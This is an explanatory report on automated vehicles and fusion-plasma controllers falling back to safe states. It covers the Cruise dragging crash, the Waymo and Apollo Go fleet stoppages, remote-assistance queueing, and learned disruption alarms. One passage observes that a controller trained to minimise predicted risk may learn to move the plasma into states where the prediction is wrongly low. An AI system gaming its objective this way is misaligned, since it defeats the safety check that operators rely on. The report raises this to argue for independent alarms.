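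These notes are weak evidence for exactly what happened. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator. The first operator may also have confused the two cars, because Exponent describes the woman on the Nissan's bonnet and roof but not on the robotaxi's. But both accounts suggest that an operator could have noticed something wrong if the car had waited five or ten seconds.

It is less certain that the operator would then have kept the car still. According to notes Cruise employees made the next morning, the company's remote assistance centre had classed the crash as a "minor collision", for which the design allowed a pullover. A person who saw the same images but did not check under the car could have approved the same movement.

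### Why a minimal risk condition may not have minimal risk

Leaving the lane is often the right decision. A stationary car can be dangerous to its occupants, as it was when two Teslas stopped on motorways in Florida and Arizona. A car stopped in a city lane can delay an ambulance, and by the summer of 2023 San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. According to Cruise's recall report, the manoeuvre after a collision was meant to minimise safety risks and "other disruption". Koopman suspects that public criticism of blocked lanes influenced the rule, but the only reason given in the published investigation is reaching a minimal risk condition.

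Koopman also criticises that term. The SAE definition requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but not the lowest risk available. He notes that safety is outside the stated scope of the SAE document containing the definition. Cruise's car had already stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, and it injured the pedestrian further while moving towards a supposedly safer place.

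Stolte and colleagues had pointed out that a car may be in danger where it stops. The Cruise crash shows that moving to the stopping place can also be dangerous. The roadside may be safer than the middle of the road, but moving there is wrong if someone is under the wheels. Also, the definition concerns the risk of a crash, whereas here the crash had already happened.

Let *p* be the probability that moving the car would injure someone under or against it, and *q* the probability that another vehicle would hit the car if it waited. If both outcomes would be equally harmful, the car should wait whenever *p* is greater than *q*.

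The correct response after a collision depends on both the collision and the road, as two examples with invented probabilities show. On a city street, a ten-second wait might carry a risk of one in 100,000. Even if only one in 50 reported side impacts with a pedestrian were really a frontal impact that had trapped the person, moving would be 2,000 times as risky as waiting. On a dark motorway, the same wait might carry a risk of one in 1,000. If the car had only scraped another vehicle there and the chance of a trapped person were one in 100,000, it should leave the lane. Cruise's rule did distinguish between collisions, but it relied too heavily on the reported side of impact.

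### Koopman's recommendations and their costs

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance before moving after a collision, even under public pressure to clear the road. If someone answers within ten seconds, the wait causes little trouble, especially after an injury, when a human driver would have to stop anyway. It causes more trouble if the phone network fails or many cars need help at once.

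Engineers therefore have to decide what the car does if nobody answers. After a possible collision with a pedestrian, it could stay stopped with its hazard lights on. After a minor collision between two vehicles, it could pull over when the wait expires. This would still leave some cars stopped in traffic, but fewer than if every car had to stay still until someone answered.

Koopman also says that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. Taken literally, this rule could immobilise a car after it hits a traffic cone, if the software cannot identify the cone and has no view under the car. Koopman points out that recognising the legs in the side camera's image would have prevented the dragging. However, someone lying entirely under a car might not appear in any camera. A sensor underneath would help, but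 it would add hardware to clean and maintain.

A cheaper improvement would be for the software to assume for a while that a pedestrian who disappears from the sensor data a few metres from the car is still nearby. If this rule applied all the time, cars would stop for people who had already walked away, but after a collision a few seconds of unnecessary caution would do little harm.

Koopman also argues that Cruise too soon removed its safety drivers, employees in the car who could take over. A safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging, but is less certain to have prevented the first contact, because people react slowly to unexpected hazards and drivers supervising Autopilot often failed to act. Having an employee in every car would remove the saving that makes driverless taxis attractive, but a company could keep safety drivers only until its software had a better record.

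His advice that remote staff should immediately report any possible injury to the emergency services has almost no downside. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did. Emergency crews arrived within eight minutes and used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while the crews freed the woman. She survived with severe injuries.

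### The recall and what followed

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 automated driving systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software could wrongly make the car pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The company estimated that a similar collision that risked serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

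The October crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, after just over five million miles. The chance of at least one such crash in that distance would be about 39% if they happened once every 10 million miles, and about 5% if they happened once every 100 million. A single crash cannot determine the rate, but it fits the more pessimistic end of Cruise's range better. At one crash per 10 million miles, a fleet of 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would have one about every 15 weeks.

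Cruise stated that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before returning that fleet to service. The recall report does not explain whether the new software locates impacts more accurately or keeps the car stopped after more kinds of collision. The second change would offer broader protection, because it would not depend on finding a person whom the sensors can barely detect. The report also mentions no requirement to wait for remote staff.

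The update addressed only what a car does after a collision. After two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks, NHTSA was already investigating how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians before a collision.

Cruise's handling of the crash damaged the company further. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the company kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Its first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

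A Zoox robotaxi had a similar failure in May 2025, when an electric scooter hit the empty car in San Francisco and the rider fell beside it. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), the robotaxi was stationary and then started to move, but did not touch the rider. Singh (2025) relays a slightly different account from the company, in which the car was turning slowly when the scooter hit it and kept turning before it stopped. Zoox paused its driverless service and updated the software within about a week.

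## Robotaxi fleets that stopped when many cars needed help at once

Cruise's robotaxi moved again before remote staff had answered its request for help. Other robotaxis wait for an answer, but they get one quickly only if a staff member is free. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, large numbers of driverless cars stopped in the road within a few hours, and the companies could not help them all in time.

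The industry consortium AVSC (2023) defines remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations from a remote person who does not directly control the vehicle. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses this approach. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, a car sends a request when its software cannot confidently determine how to proceed, an operator indicates the safest action, and the car then normally goes ahead. A Level 3 car has its own driver as a fallback, but one team of remote assistants serves a whole robotaxi fleet.

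### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops before taking its turn to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars also sometimes requested confirmation from staff before crossing. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts.

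Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But they sent requests for confirmation faster than staff could answer them, and cars stopped at junctions with hazard lights flashing while they waited. Waymo suspended the service that evening, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard that some cars were blocking emergency vehicles and that he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask for their removal. The service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

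Outside experts first suspected that the power cut had disabled the mobile phone network and cut the cars off from the staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith considered this explanation and two others: the cars' software might have rejected every action the staff recommended, or the company might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo later confirmed a backlog of requests but did not mention the phone network. Lost connections may have lengthened some of the delays, but nobody has shown that they did.

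### What the city found

San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on the stoppage on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Axios reports that the company has only about 1,000 cars in the city, so SFCTA's figure may count some cars more than once. If each count was a separate stoppage, there was about one for every five dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed, though some stoppages happened away from signals.

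People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and police or fire crews moved at least two. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Waymo also runs a telephone line for emergency services, and the surge delayed answers there too. City officials reported that the company took almost an hour to respond in one case.

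At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had adjusted its driving software, given the hotline's dispatchers more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, when it would have more staff, or how many cars each remote operator serves. Without that last figure, the city can't calculate how large a surge the company could handle.

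### How short requests create a long queue

Suppose a company has 50 assistants on duty and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can handle 100 requests a minute. If 40 requests arrive each minute on an ordinary day, about 20 assistants are busy and nearly every car gets help at once. If a power cut raises the number to 200 a minute, the queue grows by 100 cars every minute. After three minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one must wait three minutes.

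The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose that the fleet has 1,000 cars and that each sends a request after an average of five minutes' driving. The number of cars still driving falls until their requests match the capacity of the staff:

cars still driving = 100 requests per minute × 5 minutes = 500.

The other 500 cars are stopped at any given moment, and each stop lasts five minutes. The table shows how these figures change with the number of requests, the number of staff and the time each request takes.

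| A driving car sends a request | Staff | Time per request | Cars stopped | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 25 minutes | 50 | 30 s | 20 | 30 s |
| Every 10 minutes | 50 | 30 s | About 55 | About 35 s |
| Every 5 minutes | 50 | 30 s | 500 | 5 minutes |
| Every 5 minutes | 50 | 60 s | 750 | 15 minutes |
| Every 5 minutes | 100 | 30 s | About 90 | About 30 s |

The delay rises abruptly once requests exceed what the staff can handle. Doubling the requests from one every ten minutes to one every five increases the number of stopped cars roughly ninefold. If the traffic jam also complicates each case, so that it takes 60 seconds instead of 30, the average stop lasts three times as long.

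Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the images from San Francisco were blocking others, which can make the jam worse. If an assistant answers a request from a car at the back of such a group, that car still can't move until the one in front does. Smith suggests that a company may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its software treats each car independently.

On an ordinary day, requests from different cars are mostly independent, so a company can plan for the average. If 1,000 cars send 40 independent requests a minute on average, the standard deviation is only about six, and a minute with more than 100 requests will practically never occur. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem, so their requests are no longer independent. Each request may be sensible for the individual car, since avoiding a crash is worth half a minute of an assistant's time, but testing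 the threshold for requesting help on single cars will not show what happens when they all send requests together.

### When a car should request help

Whether a car should stop and request help depends on how long the answer will take and how dangerous it is to wait. Let *b* be the amount by which an assistant's answer reduces the risk of a serious crash, *r* the risk per second that the stopped car causes equally serious harm, and *w* the expected wait. The car should request help if

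*b* > *rw*.

In the previous section's invented figures, a ten-second wait carried a risk of one in 100,000 in a city lane and one in 1,000 on a dark motorway. Suppose that waiting at the kerb is ten times safer than in the city lane. The table shows the smallest reduction in crash risk that would justify a request.

| Where the car waits | Answer in 30 seconds | Answer in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
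| At the kerb | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| In a city lane | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| In a motorway lane | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in 100 |

If an answer from staff would reduce the risk by one in 10,000, a car in a city lane should request it when the wait is 30 seconds. When the wait is five minutes, the car should cross without help or find a safer place to wait. A fixed threshold for requesting help would therefore be wrong in one of these situations. The company could instead send the current waiting time to every car and let the software adjust the threshold.

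A car without a connection cannot get help from a remote operator, so its software must choose whether to cross the junction, turn off or park. It must decide before the car stops in the middle of the road, because other traffic may then block its way to the kerb.

Requesting help earlier would also avoid some stops. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers about 330 m in 30 seconds, so if it requested help that far from the junction, it could receive an answer before arriving. Its cameras might not recognise a dark signal from that distance, but another car in the fleet could already have reported it.

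Every request also delays the cars behind it in the queue. With 50 assistants taking 30 seconds per request, one extra request adds 0.6 seconds to each later wait until the queue clears. If 1,000 more requests arrive before then, the extra request delays them by a combined ten minutes. The formula for a single car includes only that car's own risk and leaves out this delay, so the company should set a higher threshold during a surge.

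### Fewer checks at dark signals

After the power cut, Waymo began sending all its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively" and ask staff for help less often. This should keep the cars moving, but staff will catch fewer of their mistakes.

Knowing about a power cut can reduce the need to confirm that a traffic signal is dark. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 1,000 is dark, and that the software also mistakes one lit signal in 1,000 for a dark one. A signal that appears dark is then really dark only about half the time, so confirmation is useful. In a district where 90% of signals have lost power, with the same error rate, a signal that appears dark is really dark about 99.99% of the time.

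The information can also mislead the software if power has returned but the cars still have the old report. They will then rely on an observation that is again wrong half the time, and one might stop at a red light and then drive through it. Since all the cars receive the same report, many could make this mistake within minutes. Assistants who look at each junction separately are less likely to repeat an error across the fleet.

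A car also has to do more than recognise a dark signal. Police officers directed traffic at some San Francisco junctions, and a car that applied the four-way-stop rule there could drive against their instructions. Other drivers may not take turns. Smith mentions that Waymo cars had recently failed to stop for school buses, so the software does not always recognise when it has to wait.

The 7,000 crossings provide some evidence in favour of the change, but staff had confirmed some of them. Even if all had been unaided and none had led to a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300 crossings, at 95% confidence. It would be more useful to know how often staff told a car not to cross when its software was ready to, but Waymo's account does not include this figure. If they almost never did, the checks added delay and little safety.

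It seems reasonable to drop the check at ordinary junctions where a confirmed power cut has put out the traffic lights, and to keep it where an officer is directing traffic or the information conflicts. That would leave staff free for the cases where their judgement is most useful. But this approach depends on the software recognising which junctions are ordinary.

Some experts want regulators to require more than a software change. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, who wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman wants proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Both say companies should meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size. California's motor vehicle department said it was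 drafting rules on remote drivers, including how responsive they must be.

An earthquake could damage roads and the phone network as well as the power supply. Extra assistants in another city would help with a surge of requests, but they could not reach cars that had lost their connection. Koopman also recommends that Waymo hold disaster drills with city officials, which could test the response to both a surge of requests and lost connections.

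### The Wuhan stoppage

In Wuhan, a fault in the robotaxi system itself appears to have stopped the cars. From about 9 pm on 31 March 2026, people reported to the police that driverless cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had stopped in the road and could not move. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The police gave a "system failure" as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries.

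Some passengers got out by themselves. Others stayed inside because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Local media reported that some waited almost two hours. One passenger's screen showed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the emergency button. An agent answered within about 15 seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and told the passenger to get out.

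Several accounts attribute the stoppage to lost communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives this as the cause and says the loss made the cars automatically stop where they were, but it cites no official finding. The passenger's telephone call suggests that at least one car could still reach the phone network, so if this explanation is right, the fault may have been in the servers or the data connection. The city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause by September.

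Whatever the exact fault was, the cars must have shared it. If 500 cars each broke down independently once every 1,000 hours, the fleet would average one breakdown every two hours, and 100 on the same evening would be practically impossible. Robotaxis in one fleet run the same software and rely on the same maps and servers, and testing each car's brakes and sensors individually does not protect against a mistake in these shared systems.

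Under some standards, the automated driving system should perform the final manoeuvre itself (*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, 2026). If that system had failed in Wuhan, a separate fallback with a stored path, like the Safe Halt function, might still have moved some of the cars out of the middle lane. If the driving system had only lost its connection to the cloud and could still drive, it could have moved them itself.

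The stoppage also overloaded the people who retrieve cars. Retrieving a car takes much longer than answering a request remotely. If a company has ten crews and each takes 20 minutes to reach and move a car, they can clear 30 cars an hour, so the last of 100 cars waits more than three hours. Even if the company could keep the promise of help within five minutes for one broken-down car, it could hardly do so for 100 at once.

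Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan the next day. From August 2026, users reported that they could again order cars in some outlying districts. They completed rides in the economic development zone, but in Caidian they could place orders and waited a long time without getting a car. The company did not answer a news outlet's questions about the restart or what it had changed. Its updated terms, dated 18 August, list network faults, lost communications and power failures among the known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

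### A catalogue of stops that caused harm

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of incidents with driverless vehicles, mainly harmful stops, from news reports, a legislative hearing and filings by San Francisco authorities. Their table has 11 entries from 2022 to 2026, and they classify each as a failure of perception, planning, control or some combination.

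In one entry, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach district in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In another, several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. A robotaxi in the same city stopped in front of an ambulance responding to a mass shooting. All these cars may have reached what their software classified as a minimal risk condition.

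The table shows that such failures happen but not how often. Five of its 11 entries come from the same hearing, one concerns a food delivery robot, and several describe vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. They also had to infer the type of failure from public descriptions, so a car that appears to have planned badly may have been waiting for a remote assistant.

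They propose that cars should understand people at the scene, including gestures from police officers and spoken instructions such as a request to pull over. An officer could then move a stopped car without calling the company, which would have helped in San Francisco when the hotline was slow. This would also work without a phone connection if the software ran in the car.

The evidence that driverless cars can read traffic controllers' gestures comes mainly from controlled tests. Tandon and colleagues cite a neural network that recognised almost 97% of gestures and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. At that rate it would still misread about 30 gestures in 1,000, and smoke, bad weather or an obstructed view could increase the errors. The car must also judge whether the person has authority, since otherwise anyone could wave it through a red light. Tandon and colleagues therefore recommend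 that the software estimate its confidence in both the gesture and the person's authority before it acts.

The paper also recommends better remote assistance and, in some cases, remote driving. It mentions an unnamed company with 70 remote operators on duty at any time. At 30 seconds per request, they could handle 140 requests a minute, which would not be enough for the surge in the example above. Remote driving would probably take longer than answering a question, so the operators could handle fewer requests.

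### Chinese rules on lost connections and remote staff

China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, GB 44721-2026, addresses a car's dependence on remote staff. According to ifeng, the version submitted for approval in June 2026 requires the automated system to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself if communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, and the manufacturer may not leave the problem to remote staff. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) explains that an earlier draft would have further limited remote staff's role in driving a Level 4 car. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance, but the exact wording may differ from the June version.

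Much depends on what regulators accept as "reasonable". The Wuhan cars apparently stopped without instructions from anyone, so a rule that only required cars to respond on their own might have permitted what they did. To prevent a repeat, the rule would have to require cars to leave the traffic lane when they safely can.

Smith has spent four years seeking a similar minimum in SAE's definitions. He says a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4. That would matter to a robotaxi company because Level 3 requires a driver who can take over, and a driverless taxi doesn't have one.

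Some Chinese cities also regulate the number of remote staff. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes measures for test and demonstration vehicles in Shanghai, effective from 30 October 2026, that require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for up to three cars with official approval. Jiangmen requires at least one officer for every three cars. At that ratio, a fleet of 1,000 needs at least 334 officers. If each could handle a request in 30 seconds, together they could handle 668 a minute, more than three times the surge in the example.

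Such a ratio would absorb most surges but remove much of the saving from driverless operation. A company could reduce the cost by training other employees to help in an emergency, provided they practised often enough to answer correctly. A regulator could also set a maximum waiting time for a simulated citywide power cut and let each company decide how to meet it. This would give companies a reason to reduce unnecessary requests as well as hire staff.

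Shanghai's measures also require a company to bring an immobilised driverless car to a minimal-risk state and send staff to it within 15 minutes. This is a modest requirement for one car, but a company with 100 cars stopped at once would need almost as many crews on call, unless most of the cars could still drive themselves to the roadside.

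## Fusion experiments that shut down on a learned alarm

A stopped robotaxi can wait for a person to answer, even if it blocks a street, but a fusion experiment may have to begin an emergency shutdown 30 milliseconds before its plasma collapses. A computer therefore has to decide, and researchers at several machines have given that decision to a learned alarm.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles. The plasma carries a large electric current, which supplies part of the magnetic field. Each experimental run, called a discharge or shot, typically lasts seconds.

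A disruption is a sudden loss of plasma confinement. In present machines, the plasma first loses its heat in about a millisecond, and its current then decays over a few to a few hundred milliseconds, according to *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The heat can damage the wall. The falling current puts strong forces on the surrounding structure and can also create a beam of runaway electrons, which travel at nearly the speed of light and can damage whatever they hit.

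How often runs disrupt depends on the machine and how close to its limits operators run it. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 3–4% of routine runs disrupted at JET, a large European tokamak. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) reports higher shares in research databases, 14.5% for DIII-D in San Diego and 31.4% for EAST in China.

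### An emergency shutdown in milliseconds

The fallback is a disruption mitigation system, which ends the run but limits the damage. It fires gas or frozen pellets into the plasma, which then radiates its energy over the whole wall instead of depositing it in a few places. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, will use pellets of hydrogen and neon that shatter just before they enter the plasma. *ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (Jachmich, 2025) gives their speed as 1,800 km/h. Even at that speed, a pellet takes 10 ms to travel 5 m.

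ITER's system needs about 30 ms of warning, according to *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning* (Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang, 2019). Aircraft certification allows a pilot one second to recognise an engine failure, which is more than 30 times as long.

Smaller machines can respond faster. At EXL-50U, a tokamak built by the Chinese company ENN, the computers take less than 1 ms to collect the measurements, calculate the risk and issue a command, and the gas valve opens within another 0.5 ms. In a test run, the plasma's temperature collapsed about 5 ms after the trigger, and its current began to fall after about 13 ms. The 5 ms figure is rough because the instrument measured temperature only every 20 ms. Zhou and colleagues require a warning of at least 15 ms, and the plasma's response takes up far more of that time than the computing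 does.

### Learned controllers that shape the plasma

Neural networks also control the plasma during normal operation, when magnetic coils must continually correct its position and shape. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, to control these coils on TCV, a Swiss tokamak. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) addresses the method's limited accuracy, persistent small errors and long training for each new task, and reports tests of the improved controllers on TCV.

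Researchers have since developed learned controllers for other machines. Conventional controllers first reconstruct the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network that skips this step and reached its targets in the first run without further tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites similar work for the Chinese machines EAST, EXL-50U and HL-3. Such controllers are still experimental. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping on TCV with a different kind of network, but leaves its use in routine operation to future work.

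A learned controller can also steer the plasma away from a disruption. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo et al., 2024) describes a controller that avoids tearing, in which magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and let it escape. One network predicted the likelihood of tearing from live measurements, and Seo and colleagues used it to train a second network that controlled the plasma. On DIII-D, the system forecast possible tearing up to 300 ms ahead, according to GlobalSpec's *Taming tokamak plasma with AI*, and kept the plasma in a high-performance state while avoiding the instability.

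A controller trained to minimise a predicted risk may learn to move the plasma into states where the prediction is wrongly low. The emergency alarm should use a separate predictor, because an alarm that used the same one would miss those states too.

### Learned alarms

In the Simplex designs for taxiing aircraft, engineers calculate the recoverable region and verify the fallback in advance. Nobody can yet do this reliably for plasma disruptions, because they involve many physical processes on very different scales of time and distance. Researchers therefore train a predictor on past runs to estimate how close the plasma is to disrupting, and use that estimate to decide when to trigger the emergency system, which is itself simple.

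Kates-Harbeck and colleagues trained a deep neural network on records from JET and DIII-D. Every millisecond, the network computed a score from measurements such as the plasma's current, density and radiated power, and it triggered the alarm if the score exceeded a threshold. They measured performance as the probability that a run that disrupts gets a higher score than one that does not, using only data from at least 30 ms before the disruption. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. On DIII-D the network achieved 0.922, slightly below the best older method's 0.937. On JET it achieved 0.952, compared with 0.893 for the best older method, even though JET had replaced its carbon inner wall between the training and test runs.

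Those results came from archived data, and the team acknowledged that only live operation could settle the question. Zhou and colleagues list several live systems. At DIII-D, a predictor built from many decision trees ran in more than 900 discharges and gave several hundred milliseconds of warning. At J-TEXT in China, an alarm closed the fuelling valve an average of about 40 ms before an expected disruption. In 2025, researchers at KSTAR in South Korea reported combining prediction with mitigation.

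The 2026 results from EXL-50U come from a network that used eight measurements and was trained on earlier runs. In 160 later runs, it detected 42 of 51 disruptions at least 15 ms ahead (82.4%) and raised false alarms in 18 of the other 109 runs (16.5%). In earlier tests on randomly mixed runs, the false-alarm rate was 7.2%. Zhou and colleagues explain that random mixing makes the training and test runs more alike, so the predictor seems more accurate than it is. A live alarm always faces future runs, so 16.5% is the better guide to its false-alarm rate in use. The team demonstrated the gas injection in a separate run, so the detection rate does not measure how much damage the complete system would prevent.

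### When to abort

The right alarm threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm ends a useful run, while a missed disruption can damage the machine. Even a successfully mitigated disruption loses operating time, according to *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023).

Let *p* be the probability that the plasma will disrupt if the run continues, C_F the cost of an unnecessary abort and C_M the cost of a missed fault. If the system aborts, it wastes C_F whenever no disruption was coming, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)C_F. If it continues, the expected cost is *p*C_M. It should therefore abort when

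*p*C_M > (1 − *p*)C_F, or *p* > C_F/(C_F + C_M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the alarm threshold is 50%. If a miss is 50 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, the threshold is about 0.1%. The threshold should therefore be lower in a full-power run than in a low-current test, where a disruption does less harm.

The calculation assumes a correct abort prevents all the damage. If mitigation prevents only half of it, C_M/2 replaces C_M and the threshold in the 50-to-1 case rises to about 4%. The formula also treats the decision as final, whereas a real alarm recalculates the risk every few milliseconds. If a disruption is probably half a second away, the system can wait for better evidence. So *p* should be the probability of a disruption that would come too soon for a later alarm to help.

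### One thousand runs

Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs would disrupt, and an alarm detects 95% of these in time but also sounds in 5% of the other runs. The alarm would give 95 correct warnings and 45 false ones, and miss 5 disruptions. Almost a third of its warnings would be false, despite the 5% false-alarm rate, because normal runs outnumber disruptive ones nine to one.

The table keeps the same alarm but makes disruptions rarer. It expresses costs in units of one unnecessary abort, with each miss costing 50.

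| Disruptions per 1,000 runs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Share of alarms that are correct | Cost with the alarm | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 5 | 68% | 295 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 0.5 | 16% | 75 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 50 | 0.05 | 1.9% | 52 | 50 |

With 10 disruptions per 1,000 runs, five out of six alarms are false, but acting on every alarm still does much more good than harm. If there is only one disruption per 1,000 runs, 1.9% of alarms are correct, just below the 2% needed to make aborting worthwhile, so acting on them does slightly more harm than good. An alarm that works well on an experimental machine could therefore be useless on a very stable one unless its designers reduce the false alarms.

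In these figures, an alarm is correct only if it arrives in time. If 10 of the 95 correct alarms in the first row had instead come less than 30 ms before the disruption, the pellets would have arrived too late. The system would then have had 15 misses instead of 5, and the cost would have risen from 295 to 795. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues therefore count a late alarm as a miss, as do Zhou and colleagues.

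A late alarm can still have some value. Jachmich describes injections made after the plasma has lost its heat, which reduce the forces and the remaining heat load while the current decays. An alarm may come too late to protect the wall from the first burst of heat but early enough to limit the forces, so engineers need to count misses separately for each purpose.

### Scores and probabilities

The 2% threshold works only if the predictor's probabilities are calibrated. If the true probability of a disruption were only 0.4% when the predictor gave 2%, the system would abort 249 harmless runs for each disruption it mitigated, losing 249 units to save 50. If the true probability were 10%, the system would not act until the risk was five times the intended level.

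A neural network's raw score is often not a probability of this kind. Disruptions are rare in the training data, so developers often give them extra weight, as Kates-Harbeck and colleagues did. This helps the network learn, but it tends to raise every score. If the only difference between training and operation is how common disruptions are, engineers can correct the score with

true odds = reported odds × (real odds of a disruption / odds in training).

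For example, a network trained on equal numbers of disruptive and normal runs might output a 50% chance of disruption, or odds of 1 to 1. If only 10% of real runs disrupt, the real odds are 1 to 9, so the corrected probability is 10%. The correction fails if the warning signs have changed, for instance after the machine gets a new wall.

Koshizuka and Yaguchi examined what a predictor should learn to estimate. Many earlier predictors learned only whether a run would end in a disruption. The one they tested often warned more than a second ahead on DIII-D and EAST, but its score also rose early in runs that ended normally. Other models estimated the full distribution of the time until a disruption, including times too distant to matter for an alarm. The method that did best on both machines focused on the near future, using a training target that is 1 shortly before a disruption and falls gradually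 to 0 at earlier times.

The resulting score lies between the probability of a disruption within a shorter period and the probability within a longer one, so it cannot be used directly in the cost rule. The researchers instead set the threshold so that about 1% of normal runs in a calibration set would trigger a false alarm. This is practical, but it fixes the false alarm rate without considering how much harm a miss would do.

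They scored the alarms at a 40 ms deadline with the F1 measure, which combines the share of disruptions caught in time and the share of alarms that are correct. The alarm in the 1,000-run example would score 0.79. The best average F1 score was 0.78 on EAST, 0.38 on DIII-D and 0.31 on Alcator C-Mod, a US machine. Disruptions are most common in the EAST data, which makes a high score easier there, but this cannot explain why C-Mod scored lower than DIII-D.

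The threshold caused part of the difficulty. Three copies of the same model, trained on the DIII-D data from different random starting points, scored 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61, but their ability to rank dangerous runs above safe ones varied much less. A tenth of the DIII-D database contains roughly 740 normal runs, so the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the seven or so with the highest scores, and a few unusual runs can move it a long way.

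### Steering away, shutting down or firing the pellets

Emergency mitigation should be the last choice. *Requirements for Triggering the ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (de Vries, Pautasso and colleagues, 2016) defines its trigger as the decision that control action can no longer prevent the disruption. With more warning, the control system can try a less drastic response.

| Response | What the system does | Warning needed | Cost if unnecessary |
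|---|---|---|---|
| Steering away | Changes the heating, fuelling or magnetic fields | Enough to change the plasma's course | Usually some performance |
| Controlled shutdown | Reduces the plasma current gradually | Much more than emergency mitigation | The rest of the run |
| Emergency mitigation | Injects gas or shattered pellets | About 30–40 ms for ITER | The rest of the run and time to recover |

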